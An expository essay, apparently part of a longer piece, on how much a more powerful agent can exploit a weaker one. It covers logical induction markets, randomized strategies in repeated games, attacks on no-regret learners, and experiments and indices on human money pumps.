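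All this work lets the market anticipate many facts that only a much more powerful agent could prove directly. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run on later inputs. For each input, the statement that the output is one of these three numbers is easy to write down but slow to verify. A logical inductor eventually prices every new statement of this kind close to $1 without running the program, because otherwise an efficient trader could profit by buying them all. A stronger trader who has run the program then gains almost nothing from knowing that the statement is true.

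The algorithm needs a great deal of computation. It finds its prices by trying one list after another and checking each against every relevant way of labeling the sentences true or false, and each added sentence can double the number of labelings. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm tries things, and they call the algorithm impractical. They also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to settle near $1.

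The guarantee also covers only the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still satisfy the definition, because a finite number of bad days cannot produce unlimited losses. An agent that trades for only a few thousand days could have bad prices the whole time. *ARCHES* notes that there is no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs, and calls for future work to provide one.

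### A trader outside the protected class

The algorithm's list leaves out traders that need more than polynomial time. To see what such a trader could win, suppose the nth question is whether the 2^n-th binary digit of π is a 1. Each question is short, but as far as anyone knows, answering it takes about twice as much work as answering the one before.

Suppose the market cannot predict these digits and prices each share at 50 cents. A slower but more powerful trader calculates the digit first, then buys a share if it is 1 and sells one if it is 0. Either way it gains 50 cents when the proof comes out. If it waits for each bet to settle before making another, it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and after 1,000 bets it has won $500. If it reinvests all its winnings, it doubles its money each time, turning $1 into $1,024 after ten bets and about $1.1 trillion after forty.

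*Logical Induction* proves that the market's prices approach 50 cents if the questions are easy to write down, each has a provable answer, and the answers are pseudorandom, with half of them true. Pseudorandom here means that no efficient method of selecting questions, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out a set whose proportion of true answers differs from half in the long run.

Our questions meet the first two conditions, but nobody has proved that the digits of π meet the third. They might fail it simply because the pricing algorithm, which uses far more than polynomial time, can calculate these particular digits itself. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function. The function's usual form gives 3, 7 and 61 as the first three positions, but the fourth is too large to write out in full, so the stronger trader in this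 version couldn't exist in our universe.

Another construction uses the self-referring sentences from before instead of π. For each day there is a sentence equivalent to "the market's price for this sentence on this day is below 50 cents". The stronger trader runs the market's algorithm to find the day's price before it places an order. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader buys a share that will pay $1. Otherwise the sentence is false, so the trader sells a share that will pay nothing. It gains at least 50 cents every time. It also obeys the rule against sudden switches, because it has fixed its order in advance.

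This works against any market whose prices come from a program, as long as its theorems include enough arithmetic to describe that program, so no such market is safe from every program. A logical inductor therefore has to be slow. If it could set its prices in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could run the same algorithm and exploit it. The winning trader needs an exact copy of the market's algorithm and enough time to run it before trading closes, but it doesn't need to be vastly more intelligent than the market.

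### What makes the winnings unlimited

In these constructions, the trader's winnings have no limit only because the market maker has unlimited funds. If it had $1 million, the trader who started with $1 and kept reinvesting would bankrupt it in 20 bets. A market maker can also use a pricing rule that limits its losses to an amount set in advance.

The supply of questions must be endless too. A thousand questions at one share each yield $500, however intelligent the trader is. The questions about π must also keep getting harder, because the market's computing time grows every day and would eventually be enough to answer questions of any fixed difficulty. Harder questions raise the trader's costs. Suppose that answering the nth question costs 2^n trillionths of a cent. The first 45 questions together cost about 70 cents and bring in $22.50. The 46th alone costs about 70 cents and brings in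 only 50 cents, so a trader that can bet only one share at a time should stop after the 45th, with a profit of about $21.80. A trader that could keep increasing its stakes could continue, but then the market maker would again need unlimited funds. Before the trader can collect anything, someone also has to prove the answer independently and enforce payment.

Above all, the market maker must keep trading at its listed prices with a customer who is never wrong. A person would soon become suspicious, but the logical inductor's algorithm does not use the stronger trader's orders to set its prices.

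### An agent that may refuse

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that makes choices instead of quoting prices. In each round it picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. One option might pay 0.6 for certain, and another might pay 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is infeasible with limited computing power. If the agent has no way to predict the digit, it should take the 0.6.

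Their agent learns to do this by holding an auction in each round among simple programs, called hypotheses. Each program recommends an option and bids the reward it promises that option will bring. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No program can bid more than it has, so programs that promise too much run out of money, leaving the decisions to those that keep their promises. The agent also gives every program a small allowance, so that it keeps testing programs that have failed before.

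This takes much less computation than logical induction. If the programs need about t² steps in round t, the agent needs t² steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. With minor exceptions, the agent must exceed the limit on the programs. As with logical induction, it needs a little more computing power than the class of strategies it takes into account.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's long-run average reward that holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose that in every round one option guarantees some minimum reward, and a program in the class can identify that option and calculate the minimum. In the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least as high as the average of those minimums, even if the opponent sets the other rewards.

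Suppose that in each round the agent can keep 50 cents or bet it on a digit of π. The opponent chooses the digit, knows the answer, and makes sure that the agent always loses. The programs that recommend betting will lose their money, so the agent will bet in a smaller and smaller fraction of rounds. The same holds if the opponent can predict the agent itself. For example, one option might pay 50 cents, while the other pays $1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and nothing if it would choose the second. The agent can never collect the dollar, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it. It learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

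Oesterheld and colleagues call this immunity to money extraction, but it applies only to the average loss per round. An agent that lost $1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose $1,000 in the first million rounds. Its average loss by then would be a tenth of a cent per round and would keep falling towards zero, but its total loss would grow without limit. Their auction can keep the total much lower. With the allowance they suggest as an example, the rewards the agent expects can exceed the rewards it gets by at most about 24 in total over the first million rounds, and about 46 over the first trillion, where 1 is the most it can get in a single round. This limit keeps rising, but too slowly to matter much to any real agent.

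A more practical weakness is that the agent considers only the current round. Suppose an opponent offers it a choice between 50 cents and 60 cents, and will offer it only 10 cents in every later round if it takes the 60. The agent takes the 60 cents and gets 10 cents a round from then on. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the agent's rewards only with the options it was offered. So refusing bad bets protects a weak agent from an opponent who knows more, but not from one who can control its future options.

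### A market that beats any given trader

The stronger trader won because it could calculate what the market would do. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which the market can calculate what the trader will do. It shows that for every trading program, another program can generate a sequence of prices on which the trader never makes a profit.

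The trading program takes the prices so far and returns the exact number of shares to hold, with a negative number for a short position, which gains when the price falls. The price then moves against the program by a fixed percentage, falling if the program holds shares and rising if it is short. If the program has no position, the price alternates between rising and falling. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% at each step. If the program buys one share, it loses 10 when the price falls to 90. If it then goes short by one share, it loses another 9 when the price rises to 99. If it then closes its position, the price rises to 108.9 and its total loss stays at 19.

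The proof allows the trader unlimited computing time and ignores trading costs, but it requires the trader's program to return each position as an exact number. If the program only returns closer and closer approximations, it may be impossible to tell whether a tiny position is positive, negative or zero, so the prices can't always move against it. Svozil shows that even in this case, some computable sequence of prices keeps the trader's total profit from ever rising above zero.

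The argument is short and correct, but it proves less than its title might suggest. Svozil presents it as a restatement of known ideas, not a new impossibility theorem. It refutes the claim that some strategy is certain to profit in every possible market, but a price that never moved would also refute that claim. The harmful prices are different for each trader, and another trader could make money on them. Svozil also proves that if a program generates the prices and they always move, a trader with a copy of the program can profit at every step. He does not claim that his price sequences could arise in a market of sensible investors.

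The result therefore has little bearing on how much a superintelligence could earn in real markets, where millions of people set prices without knowing what it will do next. It does show that intelligence alone can't guarantee a profit, because a trader can win only if prices have a pattern it can use or if it knows something about them that others don't. But a market with less computing power could use Svozil's construction to defend itself only if it could see the superintelligence's position before setting the next price. Otherwise, it would have to run the superintelligence's own program to find out which way to move the price.

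## How large an advantage does an exploiter need in repeated play?

Svozil's prices beat a trading program because they respond to the position it is about to take. An agent can avoid this kind of prediction by choosing at random. In some games this is a complete defence, however intelligent the opponent, but in others a stronger opponent can still exploit the agent. How much stronger the opponent has to be depends on which resource the weaker player is short of.

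### A coin that nobody can outthink

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins $1 from the second, and otherwise the second wins $1 from the first. Suppose the weaker player secretly tosses a fair coin before each round and shows the result. Any move by the opponent then has an even chance of winning, so the opponent's expected winnings are zero. Luck will still put someone ahead, typically by about $100 after 10,000 rounds, but a superintelligent opponent is no more likely to be ahead than any other opponent would be.

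Tossing the coin is a security strategy, a way of playing that guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both players have one in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player can guarantee winning at least a certain amount on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that amount. This amount is called the value of the game, and in matching pennies it is zero. If the rules favoured the opponent, a security strategy would only limit the player's average loss, and the player would do better not to play.

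A strategy's exploitability is the most that a perfect opponent could win against it per round, on average, above the value of the game. In matching pennies played for $1 a round, someone who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 20 cents, because the matching player can always show heads, winning 60% of the rounds and losing 40%. An opponent who never spots the habit may win nothing. Exploitability can be low even in complicated games. In 2015, a team at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em that a perfect opponent could beat by less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

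The coin-tosser is safe from exploitation, but it also wins nothing on average, even against a player who always shows heads. To profit from that player, it would have to favour one side, and a cleverer opponent could then exploit that habit.

### Running short of random numbers

Players can have trouble making a fair toss for every round, because people are bad at producing random-looking sequences and a computer program needs an outside source of randomness. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, worked out what happens to a player who has fewer tosses than rounds.

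Suppose a game lasts 1,000 rounds at $1 a round, and the player must derive all its moves from ten coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, so the player could behave in at most 1,024 ways. An opponent who knows the player's program, but not the tosses, can list them all. Each round, the opponent checks which move the player would make next in each case still on the list, and bets on the most common one. Each wrong bet rules out at least half the remaining cases, so the opponent can be wrong at most ten times. The opponent therefore wins at least 990 rounds and finishes at least $980 ahead.

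In general, the opponent's average winnings are at least as large as the player's shortfall. If the player has tosses for only 80% of the rounds, the opponent can win an average of at least 20 cents a round. The player can limit the loss to that amount by tossing for the first 800 of 1,000 rounds and showing heads for the rest. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the argument to all two-player zero-sum games that call for randomness. In any equilibrium of such a game (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone), the randomness each player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

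The opponent in these proofs has unlimited computing power. With 800 tosses, its list of candidates would have about 10^241 entries, too many for any physical machine to go through. If one-way functions exist, a player facing opponents limited to polynomial time can use a few tosses to stay unpredictable for much longer. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards in polynomial time. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate. A programmer can use any such function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time method can tell from real coin tosses.

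Budinich and Fortnow prove that when both players must run in polynomial time, repeated matching pennies has a near-equilibrium with far fewer coin tosses than rounds if and only if one-way functions exist. The number of tosses can be the square root of the number of rounds, such as 1,000 tosses for a million rounds, or any smaller fixed power. In a near-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a minute amount per round by changing strategy. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only once the game is long enough, and the theorem doesn't specify how long.

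Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they don't exist, a polynomial-time opponent can beat any player whose supply of randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They prove only that the opponent's average gain would be more than negligible, and leave open how much it could take.

A superintelligence that learned to reverse the function behind a particular generator could therefore win against everyone who relied on that generator. If no shortcut exists, it would have to search through the seeds, and a 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, so stealing the seed would be easier. The player can also avoid the problem by storing random bits from a physical source, since a million of them fill only 125 kilobytes.

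Computing power can partly replace randomness. Under a further assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow describe a player that needs only a number of coin tosses proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, and stays safe by running longer than its opponent. This doesn't help a weak agent facing a strong one, because an opponent with more time can try every possible outcome of so few tosses.

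Players need less randomness in games where both can gain. Hubáček and colleagues show that a fixed total amount is enough, however long the game lasts, if each player has some equilibrium that gives it more than the least the others could force on it. Players can follow an agreed pattern instead of being unpredictable, because each can punish the other for departing from it. But the weaker player then depends on its opponent wanting to keep the arrangement going.

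### How much more memory?

A player who cannot toss coins during a game can toss them beforehand and carry a list of the results. If the list has 1,000 entries and the game lasts more than 1,000 rounds, the player has to start the list again, and an opponent with a good enough memory will notice the repetition.

Game theorists model such players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines which state it enters next. A machine that works through a list of 1,000 tosses needs 1,000 states.

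Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) that a player whose automaton has many more states than its opponent's may gain almost no advantage. His theorem covers infinitely repeated two-player zero-sum games, with payoffs averaged over all rounds. Each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, within a limit on its number of states. As both limits grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if one limit is the tenth or hundredth power of the other. Neyman and Spencer show in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) that this happens exactly when the logarithm of each player's limit becomes negligible relative to the other player's limit. A player therefore needs an exponentially larger automaton to keep a lasting advantage.

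Neyman and Spencer show that in matching pennies, a player with slightly more than 2^k states can predict almost every move of an opponent with k states, and a player with 1.999^k states does nearly as well. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, shows that a single machine whose number of states is 2^k times some fixed power of k can beat every k-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds.

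Makarov's machine guesses its opponent's pattern of moves, plays the perfect reply, and switches to another guess as soon as it loses a round. Ben-Porath's earlier machine guessed the opponent's whole design, and a ten-state machine has about 10^24 possible designs. Makarov realised that the guess needs to cover only the moves the opponent makes while the opponent keeps losing. An opponent with ten states or fewer has under 41,000 such patterns. Makarov's machine tries each pattern many times, because a correct guess can still fail if the two machines are out of step.

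An opponent needs little memory to close the exponential gap in states, at least against a player who repeats a fixed list of tosses. Each possible setting of a memory counts as a state, so a memory of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) has 2^1,000 states. If the list has 1,000 tosses, an opponent with that much memory can record them as the player uses them and win every round from the 1,001st onwards.

The opponent's lack of time to learn may protect the weaker player better than the opponent's lack of memory does. A machine that tests its guesses one by one may lose an astronomical number of rounds before it starts to win, and the condition "all but a finite number" allows this. An opponent with unlimited memory can learn faster. Neyman and Spencer cite a proof that such an opponent can learn to predict nearly every move if the number of rounds grows faster than k log k, where k is the number of states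 in the weaker player's machine. For a million states, k log k is about 20 million. The weaker player can deny its opponent that much time by drawing up a fresh list often enough.

Secrecy can matter more than size. An exploiter with a copy of its victim's program needs no size advantage, because a machine with k states can win every round against a known machine with k states. If the exploiter knows everything about the victim's machine except its starting state, k² states are enough, by a well-known proof that Makarov repeats. Ben-Porath's result protects the weaker player only if that player picks its machine at random and keeps the choice secret.

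### Traders with longer memories

An exploiter can need a much smaller advantage to profit from a sequence of price changes than to beat a player who picks moves to avoid prediction. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to some amount of memory or computing time if no strategy within that limit can make a profit. In their model, the price of a single good changes every day in a repeating pattern, which may include random elements. A trader with a memory of m days sees only the last m changes before betting on the direction of the next.

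They show that for any length of memory, some market offers no profit to traders with that memory but rewards a trader who remembers one day more. Suppose the price moves up or down by 1 at random on each of three days, and the fourth day's change is the product of the first three. A trader who remembers only two of those changes can't predict the fourth, so only a trader who remembers all three can profit from it.

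Trading also changes the pattern. In the model, a correct forecast reduces the size of that day's price change by 1, because the trader has used up part of the opportunity, and a wrong forecast increases it by 1. Suppose the changes repeat the cycle −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two days sees −1 followed by 1 three times in each cycle. The next change is a fall two of those times, so the trader always bets on a fall after that pair. It is wrong on the day of the 2 and right on the other six days. Its trades reduce the six small changes to zero and turn the 2 into a 3. A trader who remembers five days could have forecast all seven changes in the original pattern.

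The model's main result is that a short-memory trader can create opportunities for a long-memory one. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market in which the long-memory trader can at first forecast two price changes in each cycle. Two others are unpredictable because they follow identical recent histories, yet one is a rise and the other a fall. Both histories begin with a change of size 30. The short-memory trader can forecast only one of these 30s, and its trading reduces that change to 29. The long-memory trader can then tell the two histories apart, so it can forecast four changes instead of two. If another long-memory trader had gone first, it would have reduced both 30s to 29, and the histories would have remained identical.

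They describe long-memory strategies as feeding off short-memory ones, but the short-memory trader loses nothing here. Its forecast is correct, and it profits too. The model counts correct forecasts instead of money, ignores trading costs and has the traders act one after another. Under its rules, the extra profit also disappears quickly, because the two newly predictable changes are of size 1 and fall to zero once the long-memory trader has traded on them.

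### Equal computers and unequal ones

According to a classical theorem, rational traders who start with the same beliefs won't trade on private information, because an offer to trade gives the information away. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) considers whether limits on computing power could lead such agents to trade anyway. In its model, exactly equal power, rather than one agent's advantage, can prevent a stable outcome.

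Each player commits in advance to a cycle of moves that repeats forever. The player's computing power fixes the length of the cycle, and the player must use that full length. Suppose that in matching pennies, the player who wants to match repeats heads, tails, and the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each move in the first cycle meets each move in the second exactly once, and each player wins three rounds. The first player could win four by always showing tails, so the two sequences are not quite in equilibrium. With longer cycles of slightly different lengths, the players can make the possible improvement as small as they like.

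If the cycles have the same length, each repetition pairs the same moves. At least one player wins no more than half the rounds and could switch to a sequence that wins them all, so no pair of sequences is stable. Li and Deng consider two players whose powers grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that these players can reach equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their powers are never equal after some point.

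Li and Deng interpret equilibrium as "no trade" and the lack of one as "trade", and much of their conclusion depends on those labels. Nobody in the model buys or sells anything, and a lack of equilibrium means only that some player would gain by changing strategy. The result also depends on the rule that players must use their full power. A player with a cycle of three moves could beat a known cycle of two in every round if it were free to use a shorter cycle. When Li and Deng allow this, no pair of strategies in matching pennies comes close to equilibrium, because one player can always gain at least a third of a point per round by switching, where a win is worth one point. The model therefore can't be used to estimate what a stronger trader could earn from a weaker one.

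### Victims that learn

Most victims would eventually notice that they were losing and do something else. Whether this protects them depends on how they learn.

Game theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action throughout. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far.

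*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this. In its example, converted to dollars, a buyer values an item at 25 cents in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and $1 in the remaining quarter. The values arrive at random, and the buyer keeps a separate record for each value. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 25 cents a round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

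A more cunning seller accepts bids of $1 or nothing. For the first 600 rounds, it gives the item free to a buyer who bids $1, and after that it charges the full dollar. When the item is worth 50 cents to the buyer, bidding $1 has produced a large gain by round 600. Each further purchase loses 50 cents, but the total stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding $1. When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gives up after round 800. The seller collects $1 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds, making $400 in all. A seller that offers more kinds of bid and times the free periods carefully can get close to $600, the full value of the items to the buyer.

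The seller can plan all this in advance, and one plan works for every distribution of values. The seller needs to know that the buyer is mean-based, but it doesn't have to outwit the buyer from round to round.

Even this seller cannot take unlimited money. The buyer can always bid nothing, so a no-regret buyer does about as well on average, in the long run, as if it had always bid nothing. The seller captures the buyer's gains from trade but can take little of the money the buyer started with. Small average losses can still add up, though, as they can for Oesterheld and colleagues' agent.

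Auctions that lure people into bidding more than an item is worth to them are unusual, but a seller can also exploit a mean-based buyer who never does this, by lowering its price over time. In the same example, the seller accepts only bids of 50 cents for the first 400 rounds, then accepts bids of 25 cents as well. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end because that bid has the better record, even though 25 cents would now win the item. The seller makes $350.

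Braverman and colleagues were interested in the auctions in which search engines sell ads. They cite a study of Bing in which most advertisers' bids were largely consistent with no-regret learning, though this doesn't show that the advertisers were mean-based. Search engines rarely publish how they set their minimum prices, so an advertiser may have to learn from experience.

The buyer can protect itself with a modest change. It still compares its results with each fixed bid, but also with how it bids when the item is worth less. When the item is worth 50 cents, it can see that its policy for a 25-cent item stopped bidding after round 800, and that copying this would have been better. Braverman and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the seller can do no better against such a buyer than charge the best fixed price.

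*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to all two-player games with a finite number of moves. It compares the exploiter's winnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what the exploiter would get by announcing its strategy in advance and letting the other player choose the best reply. If none of the learner's moves is redundant, the exploiter can get very nearly this much per round from any no-regret learner. It cannot get more, on average, if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two possible moves. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value is the value of the game, so a no-regret learner eventually does as well as a player with a security strategy, without having worked one out.

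In other games, a learner with three or more moves needs to pass a stricter test called swap regret. For each action, the test compares the learner's results in the rounds where they used it with what the best single replacement would have earned in those rounds. An investor who moved between shares, bonds and cash has no ordinary regret if they did as well as someone who held any one of them throughout. They still have swap regret if they would have done better by holding cash every time they chose bonds.

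Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the exploiter cannot get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Against mean-based learners, the exploiter can get more in every round of some games. A learner can have the stronger protection without matching its opponent's intelligence, since Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to efficiently convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), any learner whose average swap regret does not shrink to zero can be exploited in some game.

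Finding the best way to exploit a mean-based learner can be difficult. Its next move depends on the running total of payoffs for each of its actions, so the exploiter has to choose moves that steer all those totals at once, sometimes giving up money now to win more later. Deng and colleagues describe this problem mathematically but offer no efficient way to solve it.

Against a learner with no swap regret, the best long-run plan is much simpler. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out that the exploiter can play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, and can calculate that strategy in polynomial time if it knows the game. For an exploiter that has to find the strategy by experiment, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of available moves against a learner with no swap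 regret, but exponentially against a mean-based learner, even though the mean-based learner is easier to exploit.

An exploiter may also do worse against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the exploiter earns less per round than the Stackelberg value. The Stackelberg value assumes that the learners respond independently of each other, but the play of no-regret learners can become coordinated in ways that earn the exploiter less.

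A learner with no swap regret may still lose a good deal before this protects it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the exploiter's winnings can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. It also notes that having no swap regret is not always enough to protect the learner in games where players have private information or move in several stages, both common in real trading.

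## Have people been money-pumped, and does competition protect them?

A mean-based learner keeps buying from a seller who exploits it because, unlike a person, it can't investigate why its results have changed. When researchers ran money pumps on volunteers, the volunteers soon saw what was happening and changed their answers. Outside the laboratory, money pumps are hard to find, although sellers profit from people's mistakes in many other ways.

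### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The pumps in these experiments exploit an inconsistency called preference reversal, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. People see two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Few do the opposite. A likely reason is that people pricing a bet start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing, but give the prize less weight when they choose between bets.

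A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records Lichtenstein running a money pump on a student in an interview. Bet A gave an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. On average, A was worth about 385 points and B about 386. The student chose B over A all three times, but he priced A at 500, 650 and then 550 points, and B at 400 each time.

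Lichtenstein sold him A for 550 points. She then offered him B in exchange for A, and he agreed, saying that he was losing money. She then bought B for 401 points, one more than his own price. He now had neither bet and was 149 points down. He asked how many times they would do this, and she told him she could go on indefinitely if he stuck to his answers.

He had understood the trick within one cycle, but he didn't want to change any of his answers. To be consistent, he would have had to price A below 400, which felt wrong to him, or choose A over B, when he was sure he would be happier playing B. He kept his inconsistent preferences even though he saw exactly how they could make him lose points. Someone who sees this can refuse to repeat the trades.

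The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they acknowledged that the data, taken at face value, suggested that even the simplest human choices follow no principle of optimization. They gave their subjects financial incentives, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had done in 1973. *Preference Reversals*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, reports that the overall rate of reversals changed little in either study.

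Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined the existing data and found that people's prices agreed better with their choices when the incentives gave them a reason to state their true prices. Under those incentives, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. If that is right, many reversals are random errors, which an exploiter can profit from but can't count on happening again. Lichtenstein's student doesn't fit this explanation well, since he gave the same pattern of answers three times and defended it.

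### Learning from a loss

The student lost only points. Economists later ran money pumps as formal experiments, starting with *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes what several of the later studies found.

In an experiment that Chu and Chu published in 1990, anyone whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. When they repeated the tasks, people quickly learned to give answers that couldn't be exploited, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical bets, including ones where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly adjusted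 by lowering the price they put on the long shot. In a 2007 study by Cherry and Shogren, explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples also worked, even though nobody lost real money. After either kind of lesson, people also tended to put lower prices on unlikely prizes in general, even with no second bet to compare.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results explain much about ordinary life, where people rarely suffer such immediate and obvious losses. They ran repeated auctions without any pumping to test whether market experience alone would have the same effect. The auctions reduced another well-known inconsistency, that people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but did not reduce preference reversals.

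One reason to expect only patchy learning is that only some mistakes in a market lose people money. Suppose someone bids $6 for a mug that is worth $4 to them, in an auction where all the winners pay the same price. If the price is $5, they lose a dollar and have a reason to bid less next time. If it is $3, they get the mug for less than it is worth to them, and if it is $7, they don't buy one. In those two cases they don't learn that they bid too much. In theory, repeated trading should still correct the mistakes of the people whose bids set the price, because those mistakes are costly, but Loomes and colleagues found reason to doubt even this in the auctions.

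People can keep an inconsistency for years if nobody exploits it, but someone who exploits it openly teaches them to get rid of it.

### How much could a trader take from a shopper?

In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could make from inconsistencies in a shopper's ordinary purchases, as a share of what the shopper spent.

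*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two purchases, which can be illustrated with apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2. The shopper buys one apple and two loaves for $5, although two apples and one loaf would have cost only $4. In the second week the prices are swapped. The shopper buys two apples and one loaf for $5, although the first week's basket would have cost $4. Each week the shopper turns down a cheaper basket that they buy in the other week.

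Suppose a trader starts with one apple and two loaves. In the first week the trader sells them to the shopper for $5 and buys two apples and one loaf for $4. In the second week the trader sells those to the shopper for $5 and buys one apple and two loaves for $4. The trader has made $2 and has the same stock as before. The shopper spent $10, so the index is 20%.

The shopper pays $10 with or without the trader. The trader makes $2 by buying each basket in the week it is cheap, and the shopper could have saved the same $2 by buying the baskets in the opposite order. The index measures how much someone could have taken, so a high index is no evidence that anyone did.

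In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) calculates the index for the supermarket records that Echenique and colleagues used, which cover 494 households, 375 products and 26 weeks. Of those households, 396 made inconsistent purchases. Their index averages about 6% and is at most about 28%. These are shares of the spending within a cycle of inconsistent purchases, not of the whole grocery bill. If a cycle consists of two $50 shopping trips, 6% is $6. To profit, a trader would have to store and deliver the groceries for less than $6.

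Many of these households may have had consistent tastes. Lanier and colleagues show that someone who shops by outdated prices can look inconsistent. If the prices of apples and bread swapped every week, a shopper who always went by last week's prices would buy more of whichever had just become expensive, as in the example. The shopper's problem would be a lack of information, as it was for the mathematician who sold a ticket without knowing the proof.

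The index can be hard to calculate because a long record contains so many possible cycles. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of ten purchases each. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that calculating the average or median over all of a shopper's inconsistent cycles is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is always quick. Kader estimates the average by repeatedly shuffling the purchases, checking only the cycles that each order produces, and correcting for how often each cycle turns up. This gives an average of 6.07% for the supermarket data, compared with 6.10% when researchers ignore cycles of more than four purchases.

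This difficulty doesn't protect shoppers, because a trader wants the best cycle, not the average one. Smeulders and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm to find the cycle with the highest index. In the supermarket data, the highest index averages about 9% across households and reaches 40% for one of them.

Lanier and colleagues prefer a measure they call the total money pump, which is the most a trader could make from the whole record by matching the same baskets to different dates. It is also easy to compute, and they prove that it equals the amount the shopper overspent, on the most charitable assumption about their tastes.

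The total money pump also counts some behaviour that is hard to call irrational. Suppose someone buys one loaf when bread costs $1 and two loaves when it costs $2. They spend $5, but buying two loaves in the cheap week and one in the expensive week would have cost $4, so their total money pump is $1. They may have had guests in the expensive week. Echenique and colleagues' index doesn't count this case, because someone who spends only $1 in the cheap week hasn't shown any preference between one loaf and two.

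Lanier and colleagues also find that a trader who foresaw every price and purchase would make no more per purchase, in the long run, than one who knew only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs. Suppose apples and bread are equally likely to be the expensive item each week, and the shopper always buys more of the expensive one. A trader who knows only this can stock up on each when it is cheap and make about $1 a week, the same as a trader with perfect foresight. This assumes that storage is free. If the apples could spoil, foresight would probably help.

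### Why are real cases so rare?

Someone who had spent months trying and failing to think of a genuine case of money-pumping started an online discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*. They suggested that pumps might be too difficult to set up or too unprofitable, or that people might be good at spotting them. Pumps might also be common but hard to recognize, because the exploiter takes time, affection or status instead of money, or because victims persuade themselves that they are getting something new each time.

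The closest case to a real circle was an acquaintance of one commenter. He would buy a games console, realize he couldn't pay his rent, and sell it for much less than he had paid, then do much the same again a few months later. His friends got cheap consoles, but nobody admitted to encouraging him, and another reader thought he was simply bad at budgeting.

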